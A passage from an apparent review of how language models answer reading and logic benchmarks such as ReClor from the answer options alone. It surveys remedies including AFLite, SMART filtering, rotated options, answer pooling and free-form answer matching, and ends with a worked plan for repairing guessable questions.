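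The model has to infer the passage instead. The options in the headlights question show that the passage is about laws on headlight use and that headlights are optional in some places. A good reasoner might suspect that drivers who use headlights are safer where headlights are optional, but that making them compulsory brings no benefit. That would be a sound reason to choose B. A model that chose B because it mentions "very careful drivers", without inferring the puzzle, would have used a cue or a lucky hunch.

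The ARC traces show facts being recalled and implausible options being ruled out. Both strategies are legitimate on ARC, since knowing that rabbits don't eat mice is part of what a science test measures. On most ReClor questions they would count as shortcuts, because the right option is usually right because of its relation to the passage, and choosing the most believable statement bypasses the skill being tested.

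A check suited to ReClor could work like this:

1. Give the model only the four options, in several orders, and record its choices.
2. In a separate prompt, have it write the missing argument, including the conclusion and the evidence.
3. Have a judge compare this argument with the real passage, and have people check a sample of the judgments.
4. Give the model the options again with the argument it wrote, and then with an argument it wrote for an unrelated question.
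5. Report the results separately for guesses with and without a recovered argument.

The fourth step adapts the random-question control from 2024. If an invented argument helps the model no more than an unrelated one, the model probably did not reach its answer by inferring the passage. Researchers could run this check on the validation questions, but they would still need recent exam questions to rule out memorization.

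There appear to be no published options-only results on ReClor, LogiQA or the LSAT for models from 2025 or 2026. The closest result comes from Ovcharov's exam for Ukrainian judges. GPT-5.6's scores on the removed and kept questions imply that it could answer about 60% of the whole exam from the options alone. The figure is probably too high for ReClor, whose options depend more on their passages. The judges' exam tests knowledge of the law, and a legal statement can be true or false by itself.

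Cues alone are unlikely to explain the scores of recent models given the full input. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 LSAT questions. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking scored between 97.2% and 98.8%. GPT-5 got 99.1% of the 633 logical reasoning questions right. Even if it could guess 55.7% of them from the options, as it did on ARC, it would still have had to answer 98% of the rest correctly in some other way.

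Memorization is also an unlikely explanation. Ku also used an April 2025 LSAT, which is newer than the training data of all eight models. GPT-5 answered 49 of its 50 logical reasoning questions correctly, and DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking answered all 50. An options-only score for these models would therefore be better evidence about the questions than about the models' ability to reason.

### People who answer without the passage

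In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT* (1990), Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues ran the same kind of check on people. They gave college students reading questions from the SAT, an American college admission test, without the passages. The students scored well above chance. Those with higher verbal SAT scores did better, and questions that were hard with the passage tended to be hard without it. The researchers concluded that the reading task substantially measures things other than reading comprehension.

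In a report for the testing organisation ETS, *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, Powers and Wilson (1993) describe it as reasonably well established that people can answer some reading questions without the passage, even on carefully made tests. A later study of the revised exam, *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I*, also found that people scored well above chance without the passages, and judged more than 60% of the questions flawed.

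Freedle and Kostin (1994), in *Can Multiple-Choice Reading Tests Be Construct-Valid?*, disputed what the finding meant, challenging the conclusion that the SAT did not mainly test comprehension. In a reply, *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, the critics stressed the high correlation between scores with and without the passages. But people with a large vocabulary, wide knowledge and good reasoning should do well in both conditions, even if they rely on the passage whenever they have it, and this could explain the correlation. Srikanth and Rudinger argue that a model's success without the passage does not show what it does with the passage, and the same is true of people.

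The SAT studies differ from ReClor's answer-only test because the students still saw the questions. RoBERTa-large's score of 45.8% with question and options is therefore the closer comparison. Each SAT passage also has several questions, and one question can reveal what the passage was about. *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test* (Freedle and Kostin, 1996) examined how these neighbouring questions affect guessing. ReClor has a separate passage for each of its 6,138 questions, so its test-takers get no such help.

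Yu and colleagues tested ten graduate students on ReClor, but only with the passages. A small study could test people without them. With 100 answers from each of the easy and hard sets, each score would have a standard error of about 5 points, small enough to tell 45% from the 25% expected by chance. If people did well on the easy set from the options alone, that would show that humans can recognise some of its cues. If they scored near chance, the filter models probably relied on statistical patterns that people don't notice, or the set contains many questions that the models guessed correctly by luck. Comparing people who had prepared for the LSAT with people who had not would help show how much of any success came from skill at exploiting the test's format, which education researchers call test-wiseness.

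## Repairing or replacing questions that can be guessed

When models can guess many of a benchmark's answers, the easiest remedy is to delete those questions. Builders can also rewrite the options, change how models answer, or write new questions, but these remedies take more work and some introduce new faults.

### Deleting questions

AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, is a well-known deletion method. *WinoGrande* (2019), which presents a large set of commonsense puzzles, used it first. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, then tested it on other datasets, including the sentence pairs of SNLI. With their SNLI settings, it works like this:

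1. Train a language model on a random tenth of the data, then discard that tenth.
2. Use the model to convert every remaining item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it.
3. Train a simple linear classifier on the embeddings of 50,000 random items, and have it predict the labels of the others.
4. Repeat step 3 with 64 random splits. An item's predictability score is the share of correct predictions among those made when it was not in the training part.
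5. Delete the 10,000 items with the highest scores, but none that scores below 0.75.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until fewer than 10,000 items reach 0.75, or until the dataset shrinks to a minimum size.

The repetition matters because each deletion changes what the next classifiers can learn. When Le Bras and colleagues deleted the same number of items in one pass with a single model, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the remaining items, compared with 62.6% after the full procedure.

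AFLite cut SNLI's training set from 550,000 items to 92,000, with these effects on accuracy:

| Who answers | Original SNLI | After AFLite |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, both sentences | 92.6% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 77.8% |

The smaller training set explains little of RoBERTa's 30-point fall, since RoBERTa still scored 88.3% when trained on 92,000 randomly chosen items. Human accuracy also fell by 10 points, so AFLite must have deleted some items that were easy for legitimate reasons. It deletes items whose answers a simple classifier can predict from embeddings of both sentences, whether or not a cue is involved. To target cues in the answer options, a benchmark builder would have to give the model in step 1 only the options.

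The hypothesis-only score is still well above the third expected from guessing. This may be partly because the filtered set has many more neutral items than contradictions, but the filtering probably also missed some cues.

Filtering the training data reduced reliance on some shortcuts. On one part of HANS, a test set built to expose models that rely on shared words, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 46.3% when it was trained on a filtered set of 182,000 items instead of the full data. The filtered model did slightly worse on some other tests.

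SMART filtering is a newer method for multiple-choice questions. Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, ran seven leading open models on three benchmarks and applied three rules:

- If all seven models answer a question correctly with more than 80% confidence, it is easy. Delete nine in ten of these.
- If all seven do so from the options alone, treat the question as contaminated, meaning that it was probably in the training data, and delete it.
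- If several questions have very similar embeddings, delete half of them.

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Deleted in total | Met the options-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 3,530 | 1,097 | 68.9% | 3.45% |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 8,000 | 43.0% | 4.37% |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 802 | 34.3% | 0% |

SMART filtering therefore does little to remove questions that can be guessed from cues. The options-only rule rarely removes a question because of lucky guesses, since seven models guessing independently among four options would all be right on only one question in 16,384. But the rule misses any cue that even one of the seven models fails to use. Answering correctly from the options alone is also weak evidence of contamination, because a model can use cues or infer the question.

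Scores fell after filtering, mainly because the deleted questions were ones the models tended to answer correctly. Qwen2-72B, one of the seven filter models, went from 93.9% to 83.0% on ARC. If it had answered every deleted question correctly, it would have scored 80.4% on the rest. The ranking of 29 models hardly changed, with a Kendall's tau of at least 0.95 on each benchmark. This is expected, because questions that all the leading models answer correctly do not affect how those models rank against each other.

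Harsher deletion also leaves cues behind. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) filtered QuALITY, a set of questions about long articles, by deleting every question that at least two of three models answered correctly without the article. This removed 49.7% of the questions, compared with the 15.6% expected from guessing. Without the article, Qwen3-8B, which was not used in the filtering, still scored 33% on the remaining questions, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

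### Rewriting the options

Rewriting keeps the question and tries to remove the cue. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) gives an example. The question asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given only the options, it correctly chose the engine because the others belong in a kitchen. After the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, Gemini wrongly chose the glass bottle as the odd one out.

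The repair follows the standard rule that a question's options should be alike in content. But it is a single example, and the repaired question still has an odd one out, which is now a distractor. Making this edit throughout a benchmark would teach models to avoid the odd one out.

Length is easier to even out than wording, which can determine whether an option is right. Right options in ReClor are about 6% longer than wrong ones, and an editor could trim some and extend others without changing their meaning. But if an editor softened "invariably succeeds" to "sometimes succeeds" in the distractor about whole-language teaching, the passage might support that option, and the question would have two right answers.

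MMLU-Pro expanded MMLU's four options to as many as ten, using GPT-4 Turbo to write the extra distractors. Ten models averaged 79% accuracy on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro. Balepur and colleagues checked samples of both with BenchMarker. The share of questions with implausible distractors rose from 7% in MMLU to 17% in MMLU-Pro, and the share with more than one right answer rose from 10% to 22%. In one question about how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles, the answer is "zero" and one of the new distractors is "does not change". Even a model that works out the physics correctly can only guess between them, so part of the fall in accuracy probably comes from faulty questions.

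GoldenSwag, a filtered subset of HellaSwag, had similarly mixed results. The share of questions with several right answers fell from 18% to 4%, and the share with options of unequal length fell from 52% to 43%. But the share with options that did not fit the question grammatically rose from 68% to 79%.

Models can also introduce new errors when they rewrite questions. Balepur and colleagues gave three models questions from TruthfulQA, along with the writing errors BenchMarker had found in each, and asked for corrected versions. The share of questions with two or more errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but 56% to 68% of the rewritten questions had an error that the original did not.

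None of these counts shows whether the cues are gone. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) tested this directly by fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the options alone.

| Benchmark | Answer-only accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 39% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% |
| HellaSwag | 87% | 25% |
| GoldenSwag | 93% | 25% |
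| TruthfulQA, second version | 83% | 50% |

By this measure, the repairs to MMLU and HellaSwag made the cues stronger. The second version of TruthfulQA came out after outside researchers showed that picking the odd one out worked well on the first. It keeps only one wrong option per question, so no option can be the odd one out, but the fine-tuned model learned other differences between true and false answers.

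Prompting a model with only the options, without fine-tuning it, would have missed much of this. Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro this way, and GoldenSwag looked better than HellaSwag in the same kind of test. Benchmark builders should therefore fine-tune a new answer-only model on the repaired questions, because a model trained on the original questions has learned only the old cues.

### Changing how models answer

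Another approach, circular scoring, keeps the questions but changes the format. The model answers each question four times, with the options rotated so that each appears once in every position. The question counts as correct only if all four answers are correct. A model that guesses at random has a (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256, chance of getting a question right, and a model that always answers A never gets one right.

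*DivLogicEval* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5 scored 57.3% on ReClor with one order of the options and 32.1% under circular scoring. So on about a quarter of the questions, it found the right option in the original order but missed it in at least one rotation. Average accuracy can hide this, because answers that become wrong when the options move may be offset by others that become right.

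Chung and colleagues also propose a version that gives partial credit:

score = (c/4) × (1 − H)

Here c is the number of right answers out of four, and H measures how spread out the four picks are, from 0 (always the same option) to 1 (a different option each time). A model that picks the right option twice and two different distractors once each has an H of 0.75 and scores 0.125.

Neither version weakens cues in the options. A model that always picks the most cautious option will pick it in every rotation, so its score won't drop. It may outscore a model that reasons from the passage but makes occasional mistakes, because both versions reward consistency.

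Answer pooling, which Eltahir and colleagues introduced in September 2026, makes guessing harder still. It takes several questions about the same text, mixes all their options into one list, and asks the model to match each question to an option, using no option twice. With N questions and M options, a random guesser gets the whole group right with probability

(M − N)! / M!

For five questions with four options each, the chance of guessing every answer correctly is about 1 in 1.9 million, compared with 1 in 1,024 when the model answers them separately.

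All eleven text models scored lower on the pooled version of QuALITY. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 95.5% to 92.3%, and Qwen2.5-7B fell from 70.4% to 46.7%. Eltahir and colleagues say the scores fell because models could no longer find the answer by eliminating three options written for the same question. They ruled out the longer prompt as the cause by filling the pool with right answers from unrelated groups instead of the usual distractors. Every text model then did at least as well as on the ordinary questions.

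Pooling options from several questions only partly weakens the cues in them. Between 82% and 97% of the models' picks came from the four options written for the question, compared with 20% expected by chance. The models could usually tell which options belonged to the question, and a cue can still help them choose among those four. When the article was removed, the models lost 56% of their accuracy on ordinary questions and 49% on pooled ones, so they could still answer some pooled questions without the text.

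ReClor is poorly suited to pooling answer options because each of its passages has only one question. The pool would have to mix options from different passages, and an option about headlights is easy to rule out in a question about earthquakes. On RACE, the school-exam benchmark, mixing passages raised the average accuracy of five models from 71.6% to 77.5%.

Free-form answering removes the options altogether. In Chandak and colleagues' method, called answer matching, the model sees only the question and writes its own answer, and a second model decides whether this means the same as the reference answer. They compared several scoring methods on a set of difficult maths problems, where a program can check answers exactly. Their measure was Scott's pi, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

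| Scoring method | Agreement with exact checking |
|---|---|
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Model judges each option separately and must accept only the right one | 0.43 |
| Large model grades the answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| Small model matches the answer to a reference | 0.97 |

On questions with answers in words, the best models for matching responses to a reference answer agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Without options to choose from, models scored more than 20 points lower on one set of graduate-level science questions, and several changed rank. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when they had options to discuss.

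The main drawback is that many questions have to be dropped because they make sense only with their options or have several good answers. Chandak and colleagues removed more than half of their questions for these reasons. ReClor would probably lose even more, since there are many ways to weaken an argument and a good answer may look nothing like the one the examiners wrote. Questions about weakening, strengthening, explaining and necessary assumptions alone make up about 40% of the test set.

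| Format | Lucky guesses | Position bias | Cues in the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated options | Nearly removed | Removed | Unchanged |
| Answer pooling | Nearly removed for whole groups | Reduced | Partly weakened |
| Free-form answers | Nearly removed | Removed | Removed |

### Building questions from logical formulas

Chung and colleagues wrote new questions instead. They wanted a benchmark that tests deduction without letting models use common sense, so they began with formulas and added the words later:

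1. Choose a few letters to stand for statements, and combine them into premises such as "if A, then B".
2. List possible conclusions, and use a logic program to check which ones follow from the premises.
3. Discard conclusions that follow from one premise alone, so that the reader has to combine at least two.
4. Choose four options. In one type of question only one option follows, in another only one does not, and in a third the reader has to find a missing premise.
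5. Replace each letter with an everyday sentence from SNLI or MultiNLI, varying the wording when a letter recurs.
6. Join the sentences with phrases such as "is a sufficient condition for", and correct the grammar.

In a simplified example, the premises are A → B and B → C, which together imply "if not C, then not A". A is "a man plays the saxophone", B is "a crowd waits for a bus" and C is "a dog catches a ball". The right option is then "if the dog doesn't catch the ball, the man isn't playing the saxophone". Nothing in ordinary experience connects these events, so background knowledge doesn't help in choosing it.

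The result, DivLogicEval, has 12,589 questions, 900 of which form the test set. People reviewed the grammar corrections made to the test questions. GPT-4 scored 32.2% on the test set, where guessing gives 25%. Four computer science students, who had first passed a test on similar problems written in symbols, averaged 86.7% on a sample of 60 questions.

The logic program guards against errors in the answer key but does not rule out cues in the options that make the answer easier to guess. For example, some options are plain statements and others are if-then statements, and one form might be right more often. A builder would still need to train an answer-only model on these questions to check for such cues. DivLogicEval also tests a narrower skill than ReClor because it covers only formal deduction.

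Chung and colleagues compared how much the benchmarks depend on logic by telling GPT-3.5 to answer as well as it could "without performing any logical reasoning". Its accuracy rose from 57.3% to 59.8% on ReClor and fell from 32.2% to 28.6% on DivLogicEval. They took this as support for their view that DivLogicEval relies more on logical reasoning.

The evidence is weak. No check showed that GPT-3.5 followed the instruction, and Chung and colleagues accept that it may only have reasoned less. A model cannot reliably switch off one kind of processing on request, and the extra sentence may have changed GPT-3.5's answers in other ways.

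The changes are also small. If the errors with and without the instruction were independent, each change would have a standard error of about 2 points, even with 1,000 ReClor questions. Gemini's accuracy on DivLogicEval ranged from 30.0% to 32.4% over five runs with the same prompt. Elsewhere in the paper, GPT-3.5's ordinary score on DivLogicEval is 29.6% instead of 32.2%. Using that score would reduce the fall from 3.6 points to 1. Since GPT-3.5 started only 7 points above guessing, its score would have fallen little even if the instruction had worked perfectly.

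### A worked choice

Suppose someone building a benchmark has 1,000 exam questions like ReClor's and wants to compare how well models reason about arguments. Tests with models that see only the answer choices have flagged 440 of the questions as guessable.

Deleting the 440 easy questions would take an afternoon, but it would raise the standard error of a score near 70% from 1.4 to 1.9 points and penalise models that resemble the ones used to identify those questions. It could also reverse a cue, as Gururangan and colleagues warned, so that cautious wording, for example, became a sign of a wrong answer. AFLite is no better suited, because 1,000 questions are far too few to train its classifiers.

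Free-form answers and pooling do not suit these questions either, and items made from formulas would test something else. The remaining option is to rewrite the questions. When the cues that make a question guessable follow from its logic, contrast pairs are the safest way to rewrite it.

A reasonable plan would be:

1. Retest the 440 with an answer-only model from another family, to find questions that are probably there by luck. Suppose it gets 300 right. Leave the other 140 as they are for now.
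2. Have people who know the exam sort the 300. Suppose that 100 have a cue that an editor can safely remove, such as length or an odd one out, and that 200 have a cue tied to the logic.
3. Edit the options of the 100, and make similar edits to some unflagged questions so that the editing itself does not become a cue.
4. For each of the 200, write a second passage that makes a different option right. The benchmark now has 1,200 items, including 200 contrast pairs, each scored as a unit.
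5. Have people answer every changed item with its passage, and fix any that turn out to have two defensible answers.
6. Fine-tune new answer-only models on part of the revised set and test them on the rest, rotating the parts so that every item is tested once. Keep the two versions of a pair in the same part, or a model could learn from one version which option is wrong in the other.

In the last step, guessing would give 25% with a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a score above 28% would suggest that cues remain. A lower score would be reassuring but not conclusive, because about 1,000 training items may be too few for a model to learn subtle cues. ReClor's filter models were trained on 4,638 items.

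If each edit or new passage takes 45 minutes, the 300 changes would take 225 hours, not counting the checks in step 5. A builder with only 50 hours could write about 65 contrast pairs, leave the other questions unchanged, and publish the flags so others can score the flagged and unflagged questions separately.
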